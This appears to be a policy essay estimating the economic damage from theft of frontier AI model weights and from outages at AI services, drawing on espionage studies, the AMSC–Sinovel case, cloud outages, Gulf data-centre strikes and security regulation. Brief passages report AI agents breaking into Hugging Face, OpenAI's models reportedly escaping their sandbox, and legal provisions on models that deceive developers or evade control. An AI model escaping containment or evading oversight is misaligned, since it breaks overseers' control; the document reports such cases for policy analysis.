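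When an East German industry received 1.4 more items of stolen information per million euros of output over three years (one standard deviation), its productivity gap with West Germany shrank by about 7 per cent over the next three. The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up or fall behind anyway. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the estimate using only the differences in information received that came from informants already active in 1970, and then only those that came from informants who stopped reporting. The estimated effect was larger both times. They found no clear effect when they looked for the same pattern between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had not received the stolen information.

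West German industry was on average 189 per cent more productive than East German industry in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that without espionage the ratio of Western to Eastern productivity would have been 6.3 per cent larger, which widens the gap to about 207 per cent. They understate this result by describing it as a gap 6.3 percentage points larger. In electronics and computing, the main target, the gap would have been 562 per cent instead of 416.

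In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that East Germany's productivity relative to the West's would have been 13.3 per cent lower without espionage, compared with about 6 per cent in the earlier paper. The short-term effect seems to have changed much less, since ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) gives it as 7.3 points. Small changes in method can evidently make a big difference when researchers add up effects over two decades.

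The spying was cheap compared with its estimated benefit, which Glitz and Meyersson's earlier paper put at about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget at about 31 million marks, adding East and West German marks together. Glitz and Meyersson advise caution about these figures, and the budget may leave out large costs such as salaries. Espionage also had a hidden downside, because East German industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents of their own.

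The Stasi rated as very valuable only 2.8 per cent of the items it graded, and these had by far the largest effect. Industries that were already close to West German standards also gained more, probably because their engineers could use what they received. Linwei Ding's start-up, by contrast, was poorly placed to use the material he took from Google.

Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany's theft of West German companies' secrets had no measurable effect on West German productivity. The two economies were largely separate during the Cold War, so East German companies had little opportunity to take customers from the companies whose secrets they used. Glitz and Meyersson note that the result might be different for countries competing in the same markets.

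The finding is also less precise than it sounds. Glitz and Meyersson estimated the effect on each country separately and found that the same 1.4 extra items raised East German productivity by almost 4 per cent over three years. For West Germany, the margin of error includes a fall in productivity of up to about 3 per cent. Their study is therefore good evidence that a thief can gain without competing with the victim, but weaker evidence that the victim loses nothing.

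An intelligence service that runs a stolen model only inside its own government would be in much the same position as East Germany.

### The customer that stopped paying

American Superconductor (AMSC), which designed wind turbines and made their control systems, lost far more because the thief was its largest customer. Sinovel, a Chinese turbine manufacturer, provided more than two-thirds of AMSC's revenue in 2010, according to CleanTechIQ's *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (2012). On 7 March 2011, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary secretly downloaded the source code of AMSC's control software to give to Sinovel. AMSC (2013) says Sinovel had signed contracts promising him more than $1.5 million. Later in March 2011, Sinovel refused AMSC's shipments.

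AMSC still had its software and could sell it to other manufacturers, so there was little to repair. But Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC, and it no longer needed AMSC's software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* reports that the court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. AMSC also lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Sinovel paid or agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss the court found, and was fined $1.5 million.

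These amounts overlap. The $800 million is the price of goods, before subtracting what AMSC would have spent to make them. The fall in share value reflects what investors thought AMSC would earn in future, including its profit on those same goods. Adding the $550 million, $800 million and $1 billion would give $2.35 billion, but it would count much of the loss two or three times.

AMSC also had problems besides the theft. Its *Form 10-K* for the year to March 2011 disclosed that the company had recorded revenue from some Chinese customers when it couldn't be sure they would pay. In Sinovel's case, the doubts went back to September 2010, about six months before the engineer downloaded the code. AMSC had to restate its results, admitted weaknesses in its financial controls and recorded $155.3 million of charges in a single quarter. Analysts blamed "a confluence of factors", according to the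 Worcester Business Journal. Sinovel might have cut its orders even without the stolen software, but it would have found it harder to do without AMSC altogether.

A frontier AI developer would probably lose a smaller share of its sales. It has many customers, and a stolen model loses its advantage within months, whereas turbine software can stay useful for years. But the developer could lose sales the same way if a large customer stole the model it was paying to use, ran the copy on its own machines and cancelled its contract.

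### Estimates for whole countries

The cost of a single theft is hard to establish, and totals for whole countries are much less reliable. Glitz and Meyersson cite estimates that industrial espionage costs the United States about $19 billion a year and Germany €11.8 billion, and say that both are at the lower end of a wide range. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes a 2018 report by Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, which concluded that the European Union loses up to €60 billion of economic growth and 289,000 jobs to cyber theft.

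The range is wide partly because many thefts go undiscovered and partly because people measure losses differently. Measuring development costs, lost sales or falls in share value would give three different totals for the same thefts.

Surveys of companies can make this worse. Suppose a survey covers one company in every 100, and researchers multiply the answers by 100 to get a national total. If a single company overstates its loss by €50 million, the total rises by €5 billion. Even an accurate answer can distort the result if the company suffered an unusually large theft.

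Lee-Makiyama's estimate has a more specific weakness, because it relies heavily on Glitz and Meyersson's study of East Germany. They measured what a thief gained in an economy that Western governments had largely cut off from trade, and they looked for a loss to the victim but found no measurable one. If the €60 billion estimate is based on using East Germany's gain as a guide to Europe's loss, their study does not support that step. East Germany's gain was also modest, at about 0.3 per cent of extra income a year according to *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*.

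### What share prices can show

Investors have good reason to estimate losses carefully, since mistakes lose them money. Surnow reports that small cyberattacks lower share prices only slightly and briefly, while major ones can cause large, lasting falls. But it is hard to learn much from one company's share price.

Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day in January 2025, the largest such loss in American stock-market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for about $6 million. Investors apparently concluded that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

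Nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole any model's weights. The American government later accused it of distillation, but investors who believed the $6 million figure had the same reason to sell Nvidia's shares whether DeepSeek had copied its rivals or invented everything itself. Nvidia was a supplier, and the developers whose models DeepSeek allegedly distilled may have lost much more or much less than Nvidia did. The fear about chips has so far proved wrong. Nvidia reported a quarterly profit of $59.69 billion in August 2026, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026).

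Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could give the impression that a serious breach does no economic harm. Nvidia announced the deal on 3 September 2026, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The price was $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down an investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*).

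The price doesn't show what Hugging Face would have been worth without the breach. Its shares don't trade publicly, so there is no market price from the week before to compare it with. Without the breach, Nvidia might have offered $15 billion, or the same amount it did offer. At a price of 86 times revenue, Nvidia was probably paying for Hugging Face's position in the AI industry and its future growth, which a weekend intrusion might hardly affect.

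The breach may have helped bring about the sale. In an interview reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company approached Nvidia during the summer because it needed more resources, scale and visibility. He did not say the breach was the reason, but a company that has just had to rebuild part of its systems could easily want a richer owner.

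To measure an attack's damage from a company's share price, researchers have to estimate what the price would have been without the attack. They usually base this estimate on the movement of the wider market, and they compare many attacks so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. With only one attack, they can't separate its effect from that of other news about the company.

Measuring the fall in a company's share price only from the date it reveals a theft can also miss earlier losses. On 5 April 2011, AMSC announced that Sinovel was refusing shipments and that AMSC's results would be much worse than expected. Its shares fell 42 per cent the next day, according to the SEC's *Former Executive of Massachusetts-Based Company Sentenced in Insider Trading Case* (2014). AMSC didn't discover the theft until June.

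This problem is worse for very large companies. Nasdaq Private Market valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion before the company's planned share sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. A 1 per cent change in that valuation would be $12.7 billion, almost nine times the total in the invented ledger. The effect of a theft on the ledger's scale could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements.

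Sales figures have the same limitation. Asianet Newsable also reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. If the American agencies are right, Chinese companies were distilling its models that year. Anthropic's growth shows that copying didn't ruin it, but not how much more it would have sold if its models hadn't been copied.

### Indirect losses can be enormous

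An indirect loss can still be the obvious result of a theft. AMSC's largest loss depended on a further decision by Sinovel, but Sinovel made that decision within weeks, and the purpose of the theft was to replace AMSC's products. According to AMSC, messages between the engineer and Sinovel's staff show that they knew how much harm the theft was likely to do.

Because indirect damage depends on a further decision, other people have a chance to prevent it. A court can stop a rival from selling a stolen model's services in its country, and a hospital can install a patch before an attacker arrives. But these measures may fail or come too late, and the developer controls few of them.

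Indirect losses could also be much larger than their average. The ledger's $250 million for third parties is the average of a 97.5 per cent chance of no attack and a 2.5 per cent chance of an attack that costs them $10 billion. If the attack happened, the total loss would be about $11.2 billion, and the developer's $80 million of direct damage would be less than 1 per cent of it.

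## When could the damage be direct and large?

Direct damage is a small part of the invented ledger because the developer keeps running its model after the theft. An attacker who stops the model, or wrecks the machines it runs on, can cause a large loss without anyone else having to act. Customers may bear most of it. If an outage keeps a hospital's staff from using their AI assistant for a day, they lose some of that day's work regardless of what anyone decides later. That loss is direct, even though it doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

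### Training machines and serving machines

An attacker could do direct and large damage by stopping the machines that answer customers' requests, because the developer's business would stop too, and no saved copy of the model could make up for the lost hours of service. If the attacker stops a cluster that is only training the next model, customers don't notice, and checkpoints limit how much work the developer has to repeat.

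Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe training as long, intensive computation that draws fairly steady power, usually in dedicated buildings. Inference, which is running the model to serve customers, is a more variable load on a mixture of hardware. They note that AI agents are making inference almost as demanding as training, so the two kinds of cluster are becoming more alike.

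Many accelerators can both train models and serve customers. A developer might use the same machines to serve customers during the day and to train models at night, when fewer requests arrive. If an attacker stops a shared cluster, both jobs stop. But a developer that can move machines between jobs also has a reserve. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If an attacker disabled all the machines that did this, Anthropic could in principle replace them with a little over a third of the rest, which would delay its research but restore service to customers. The switch would take time, and some of the research machines might be unsuitable. It would fail if the attacker had got into both groups of machines.

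### A day without OpenAI

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that is right, OpenAI takes in about $190 million in revenue a day. An error of $10 billion in the annual figure would change the daily figure by about $27 million.

In a one-day outage, OpenAI would probably lose much less than a full day's revenue of about $190 million. Subscribers have already paid for the month, and many customers who pay per request would send their requests the next day. Suppose 60 per cent of revenue comes from subscriptions, and the other customers postpone half of their work and cancel the rest. OpenAI then loses $190 million × 0.4 × 0.5, or $38 million, plus the cost of repairs and any refunds. In a longer outage it would lose a larger share of its revenue, which is about $5.8 billion a month, because people would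 stop waiting and subscribers would want refunds.

The customers could lose far more than OpenAI. Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for an AI assistant, or about 67 cents a day, and loses half an hour of work to an outage. If her time is worth $50 an hour, she loses $25, about 37 times what she pays for the service that day. The best evidence of how much such losses might add up to comes from failures of other software that millions of people use at work.

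### What large outages have cost

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, banks and broadcasters had to stop work, although 97 per cent of the machines were running again by 24 July, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*.

The usual estimate of the loss, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance. According to Ekonomist's *Mavi ekran krizinin ekonomik maliyeti belli oldu*, a Turkish report, the figure covers only direct losses at America's 500 largest companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The failure affected 125 of them, which lost an average of $44 million each. Health companies lost $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and six airlines $860 million. The affected companies had combined revenue of $2.24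 trillion a year, so the estimated loss equaled about 21 hours of their sales.

The $5.4 billion is an estimate that leaves out all smaller companies and all companies outside the United States. It may also be too low for some of the companies it includes. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 5,000 flights and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, says it lost $500 million, three and a half times Parametrix's average for an airline. Delta is suing CrowdStrike, which gives it a reason to claim a high figure. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* describes Delta as particularly badly affected, but also reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their help.

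Published estimates of what an outage of ChatGPT or Claude cost their customers are hard to find. The closest case is the failure of several Microsoft services in November 2026, including the AI assistant Copilot, Outlook email and Teams meetings. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group that the outage affected about 420 million people and cost employers and users about $7 billion. It lasted more than 24 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار*. Microsoft blamed a change to its network settings and found no sign of an attack.

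Anderson's $7 billion can't be compared directly with Parametrix's $5.4 billion because it covers users worldwide. Morningstar DBRS, a credit-rating agency, expected insured losses of $300 million to $500 million from the Microsoft outage and $400 million to $1.5 billion from CrowdStrike's, so the CrowdStrike failure may have cost insurers more.

Anderson's estimate comes to about $17 per person affected. If an outage at OpenAI cost 100 million workers $17 each, the total would be $1.7 billion, nine times OpenAI's revenue for the day. This is probably too high for a chatbot. The Microsoft outage mainly affected email, and a company can't move its email addresses to another provider for an afternoon, but a chatbot user can switch to a rival. Even with email, people found substitutes. newmoney's *Παγκόσμιο μπλακ άουτ στη Microsoft* reports that financial traders went back to telephones and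 fax machines.

The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada shows how much more people lose when a service fails and they have no substitute. Anderson puts the blackout's direct cost at nearly $10.7 billion in today's money. About 50 million people lost power, so the cost was roughly $214 per person, almost 13 times the figure for the Microsoft outage.

### How many people depend on a few AI companies?

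*The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the American policy group ARI, argues that the US government should treat AI as critical infrastructure, which American law defines as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. ARI notes that only a handful of companies build the models other industries rely on. It cites a 2025 survey in which 51 per cent of professional programmers used AI tools every day, and a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI at least several times a week. American forces have also used AI to choose targets in Iran.

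These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much work would stop without it. A programmer who uses an assistant every day can still write code when it fails, only more slowly. ARI also cites a 2025 study in which 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for businesses but only 5 per cent had put one into regular use. That share has probably risen since. Companies depend on AI much more once they reorganise their work around it. For example, a business that has replaced most of its customer-service staff with AI agents can't rehire those staff to cover a one-day outage.

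A single customer can usually switch to another developer's model, though a company that has built its own software around one model needs longer. If all of OpenAI's customers had to switch at once, they would find it much harder, because rivals would need enough spare machines to serve them. Anthropic has said it had too little compute to meet demand. In July 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year and expected the same in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Open-weight models wouldn't solve this problem, since they need accelerators too. An outage at the largest developer could therefore slow its competitors' services as customers moved to them.

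Rival developers' services can also fail together if they share a supplier. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for a large part of the web, had its worst outage in six years in November 2025, after a small change made a settings file larger than its systems could handle. The failure disrupted ChatGPT and Claude, among other services. A month earlier, according to Computer Weekly, technical problems at an Amazon site in Virginia caused a 15-hour outage for its cloud customers. Neither was an attack, but both show that a customer who pays for two AI services may still lose both at once.

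### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Banks and payment services were among the customers that had outages (Kahn, 2026).

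AWS designs its services to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep copies in several zones. If each of three zones had a 1-in-100 chance of failing in a year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in a million. But a war can disable several zones for the same reason. Two of the three Emirati zones went offline on the first day. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, which took the whole region out of service.

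Recovery has been slow. More than six months later, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored five in each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

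Most customers escaped permanent loss because they had time to move elsewhere. After the March damage, AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move, and most did so before the April failure, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Careem, a Dubai company, moved its services overnight. Some customers may have had no copy abroad because the Emirates generally restricts where domestic companies can keep their data. Rules that keep every copy in one small country leave them all within range of the same drones. The Emirates relaxed its policy for some domestic companies after the strikes.

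No public estimate of the total cost exists. By about two months after the strikes, AWS had waived an estimated $150 million of charges, according to daily.dev's summary of an Ars Technica report. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $37.6 billion for the first quarter, so the waived charges equalled about nine hours of AWS's worldwide sales. The $150 million excludes the cost of rebuilding and customers' losses.

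The same attack on a large AI site would cost far more. According to Hindustan Times, AI data centres tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion because of the chips. If drones destroyed a tenth of a one-gigawatt site, replacing it would cost $5 billion, nearly eight times the loss from wiping out the 90-day training run in the earlier example. Attackers could also cause large losses without hitting the chips, by cutting off the site's power. If the whole site loses its value evenly over five years, each day without power wastes about $27 million, and six months of repairs would waste about $5 billion.

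Clancy and Naugle report that in April Iran threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates meant for OpenAI, but did not carry out the threat. They argue that data centres will become strategic targets as governments come to rely on AI, but their model is conceptual and they have not yet tested it with data. The Gulf strikes are better evidence, though they happened during a war and close to Iran, and drones launched from Iran could not reach a data centre in Texas.

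### What would make the loss very large

A rough formula shows how an outage that costs customers a couple of billion dollars could become one that costs them tens of billions.

Customers' loss = people affected × daily loss per person × days × share who can't switch

The table uses 100 million people and the $17 a day from the Microsoft outage. The shares who can't switch are assumptions.

| Length of outage | Share who can't switch | Loss |
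|---|---|---|
| One day | Everyone | $1.7 billion |
| 30 days | Half in the first week, then a tenth | $9.9 billion |
| 30 days | Everyone | $51 billion |

Even the one-day outage would do mostly direct damage, unless many customers then left for good. The generalization that most damage is indirect is based on theft and doesn't apply well to attacks that interrupt a widely used service. But direct losses in the tens of billions are most likely when customers depend deeply on the service and have few substitutes, repairs take a long time, and the developer has no spare copy that it can run. These conditions don't all hold today.

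A developer is unlikely to lose every copy of a finished model, since it runs copies in many places and could easily store another offline. Repairs are also usually quick when the hardware survives. CrowdStrike's customers took days to recover, and Microsoft took about a day. Physical damage can take more than half a year to repair, as in the Gulf, and a spare copy of the model is little use to a developer with nowhere to run it.

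Most individual customers could find a substitute, but a large developer's customers probably couldn't all do so at once. How deeply people depend on AI is the hardest condition to judge, because the surveys count users rather than the work that would stop without it. If 100 million people came to depend on AI as much as on electricity, and each lost $214 a day without it, a one-day outage would cost about $21 billion.

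A war between major powers could make repairs slow, substitutes scarce and spare copies of model weights unusable all at once. If a state destroyed several large data centres in the same week, developers would still have their weights but too few machines to run them. Their rivals would have no capacity for the extra customers, and everyone would be trying to buy replacement chips at the same time.

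## Who bears the loss, and does that weaken security?

A long outage at a large AI developer would probably cost its customers more than it cost the developer, and a worm built with a stolen model could cost people with no connection to the developer more than it cost the developer or its customers. The developer has good reason to count its own losses when it decides how much to spend on security, but much less reason to count other people's.

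### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a breach would cost a developer $0.5 billion and everyone else $10 billion, about what NotPetya cost. A security measure that cuts the chance of a breach by one percentage point then saves the developer $5 million on average, and saves society, including the developer, $105 million. If the measure costs $20 million, the developer loses $15 million by paying for it, although society gains $85 million.

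Security also tends to get more expensive as it improves. The table assumes that the chance of a breach starts at 10 per cent, that removing the first percentage point costs $1 million, and that each further point costs twice as much as the last.

| Percentage points removed | Cost of each point | Worth it to the developer? | Worth it to society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to third | $1 million to $4 million | Yes | Yes |
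| Fourth to seventh | $8 million to $64 million | No | Yes |
| Eighth to tenth | $128 million to $512 million | No | No |

The developer stops spending at $7 million, when the chance of a breach is 7 per cent. Another $120 million would cut that chance to 3 per cent and prevent $420 million of expected losses, but only $20 million of those losses would fall on the developer.

These results depend heavily on the $10 billion attack, and most thefts would probably not lead to one that large. In the earlier ledger for one theft, third parties lost $250 million on average, while the developer and its insurers lost about $1.19 billion. Cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $11.9 million to the developer's side and $14.4 million to everyone, so the developer would buy nearly the right amount of security. Since part of its loss is a rival's gain, it might even buy more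 than is best for the world as a whole. The incentive problem is therefore mild for ordinary commercial theft, but serious for models that could help somebody do enormous harm and for services that customers can't do without.

### What makes developers spend more

A developer that fears for its reputation will spend more on security, but only to prevent breaches that the public would hear about. Large customers can require audits by contract, or stop work after a breach, as Meta did with Mercor. But they do this to protect their own data and have little reason to pay for the safety of a hospital they have never dealt with.

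Legal liability could close the gap completely. If courts made the developer pay the whole $10 billion, one percentage point would be worth $105 million to it. But the hospital would have to prove that its attackers used the stolen model and that the developer had been careless. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, who thought it was often unclear who is responsible for downstream harm caused by AI. They also thought that liability, purchasing rules and insurance had improved security where they applied.

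Investors want to avoid losses too, but they care about the company's own $0.5 billion loss. They can't lose more than the company is worth. That limit hardly matters for Anthropic, which a private market valued at $1.27 trillion, but a small testing company would go bankrupt long before it had paid $10 billion to victims.

Competition gives a developer with a four-month lead a strong reason to stop a rival from stealing it, but also a reason to avoid precautions that slow its research. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought competition was putting voluntary standards under growing strain. Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, so they don't expect companies alone to pay for defences against the most capable states.

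### How secure are the developers?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, contains its main public security commitments. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and logs what they do. It says it also screens employees and contractors, restricts outgoing connections from the systems that run its models, and has outside auditors check its controls.

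These are sensible measures, but an outsider can't tell from the list which attackers they would stop. Multi-party approval might defeat one angry employee but fail against a state that had recruited two. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the company's 2025 rules, similarly complains that nobody can judge the level of security from such general principles. OpenAI's newer statement of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, deals mainly with containing and monitoring the company's own models. Containment can make it harder to copy weights out of a building, but it doesn't measure how well OpenAI would resist a foreign intelligence service.

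In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI makes a stronger promise to halt development of any model that reaches the highest level of dangerous ability, which it calls Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that Astra became the first model to trigger the tougher rules, in September 2026. OpenAI writes these rules and decides which controls satisfy them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting them in August, after Astra had come close to the threshold.

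Outside estimates of developers' security are less favourable. Lisa Thiergart helps lead a group of about 40 people working on defences against states' top-priority attacks. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers had almost finished implementing SL2 on RAND's scale and were moving towards SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and rogue employees. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and others were far behind. The experts who met that July said many developers still had security closer to that of a university or start-up. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded their meeting.

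The Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026, close to Thiergart's estimate 19 months earlier. Neither estimate came with a published audit, so the comparison is weak evidence that security has stayed the same. Gekker and colleagues thought in early 2026 that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. SL4 is the first level meant to stop states. They expected SL5 to take at least five years and require government help.

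### How the rules count damage

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵, so the law apparently would not cover the theft of a model that was recently among the world's best. The law's damage threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's own rules (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*, 2025).

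| Rule | Deaths and injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to property, or loss of it |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

NotPetya's damage was well above California's $1 billion threshold but well below OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set a high threshold to make sure the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. It uses California's figure for its legal duties.

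Besides the $1 billion threshold, the California law requires that the model did one of three things in a single incident: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law counts intangible property but not a fall in the value of shares, so it would have excluded AMSC's loss of more than $1 billion in market value.

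### Would anyone have to report a silent theft?

Under the California law, a developer must report the theft of its weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If an intelligence service copies a model and uses it to sort intercepted documents, nobody is injured, so the developer doesn't have to report the theft even if it knows exactly what happened.

Even very large financial losses might not change this. Suppose a hacker uses the stolen model to write a worm, checks the code and releases it himself, causing $10 billion of damage. Because the hacker oversaw the model's work, the developer could argue that the damage wasn't reportable unless somebody was hurt.

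The law's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, under which a theft also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. But that definition affects which employees the law protects, not which incidents the company must report. Large developers must also describe how they secure unreleased weights, so outsiders at least have a commitment they can check.

When a theft is reportable, the developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A company that cared only about money would have little reason to fear the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, because the lawsuits and extra security that followed the news of a theft cost $250 million in the earlier ledger.

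KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face, though the company says it spoke to law enforcement and other authorities. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but in the law's text that exclusion covers only models that deceive their developers. A better explanation is that nobody was hurt and no one has shown $1 billion of damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED he still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

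The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about theft. It is voluntary, and OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary the code asks for. Developers that sign the code promise to keep the risk from stolen weights acceptable through adequate security, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of weights, whether or not anyone is injured. They must report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment, so a developer might argue that a theft with no visible harm didn't qualify.

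Companies publicly traded in the United States must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The $1.19 billion loss in the ledger would be about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's valuation, so Anthropic might reasonably decide that the loss wasn't material. None of these rules helps if the developer never discovers the theft.

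### What insurance pays for

A typical cyber insurance policy pays for investigators, lawyers and data restoration after an incident, and for profit lost while systems are down. Many policies also cover ransom payments and claims from people whose data leaked. Policies commonly exclude the lost value of trade secrets and other intellectual property, though wording varies and a developer could negotiate special terms.

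Such a policy might cover the ledger's $30 million response and $100 million of legal costs, which together make up 9 per cent of the total. It would probably not cover the developer's loss of customers and of its lead to the thief. Insurers have good reason to avoid covering those losses, because nobody can establish how much a rival gained from a stolen model or how long the developer's lead would otherwise have lasted.

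Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to improve security by covering costs the developer would otherwise have tried to avoid. It can also strengthen that incentive if the insurer charges careless companies more or refuses to cover them. But the insurer bases premiums on the claims it expects to pay. If the developer isn't liable for a hospital's losses, its insurer won't have to pay for them, and the premium won't reflect them.

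### What could close the gap

In the worked example, removing the fourth to seventh percentage points of risk costs $120 million but is worth only $20 million to the developer. A government could therefore pay the remaining $100 million or so, sparing third parties $400 million in expected losses. Gekker and colleagues propose this kind of joint funding, through direct payments, tax relief or contracts that reward better security. They also suggest letting developers use highly secure computing sites, perhaps with the US Department of Energy, which already protects nuclear secrets.

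Officials would struggle to tell which measures a developer would have bought anyway, so some of the money would be wasted. A legal minimum for security would make all developers pay instead, and no company would fall behind its American rivals by complying. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach a given level of security.

Deterrence wouldn't depend on how much developers spend on security. Gekker and colleagues want the American government to decide in advance how it would respond, for example with sanctions, if another state stole or sabotaged an AI model. They want it to announce enough of the policy to make foreign governments hesitate. They say American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove this in public. Deterrence would therefore probably work better against an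 attack that stops a service than against a theft that nobody notices. They also warn that an announcement could show attackers which companies are most worth attacking.

Developers could also learn from one another's break-ins, but a company that reports one helps its rivals and risks lawsuits. Gekker and colleagues propose an organisation like those that banks and energy companies use to exchange warnings, with legal protection for companies that report honestly. The government would use it to pass on intelligence about foreign attackers. Competition law could be an obstacle, and the shared records would also be worth stealing.

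Secure hardware would make some break-ins less useful. A machine normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so an intruder who controls the machine may be able to copy them. Confidential computing runs the model in an isolated part of the chip and keeps its memory encrypted. The chip can also prove which program it is running before anyone sends it the key. Gekker and colleagues propose adding a tamper-resistant module for the weights. Secure hardware would be particularly useful in cloud companies' data centres, though it wouldn't stop distillation or an engineer who remembers how the model works.

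Some of the paper's authors could profit from its advice. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors disclose these interests and acknowledge that several recommendations could expand the companies' markets. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

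The experts ranked deterrence as the most important priority, though it offers Irregular no obvious business. They ranked standards for high-level security testing, which do offer it business, second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, which only 14 people attended, so the exact order is less reliable than the general list.

### Speed and openness

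Vetting employees as thoroughly as governments do could keep out some spies, but Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict controls could slow research and drive away talented people. Thiergart says American security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose engineers are not US citizens. She also thinks dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Strict controls would also hinder outside researchers, because some safety research requires access to the weights.

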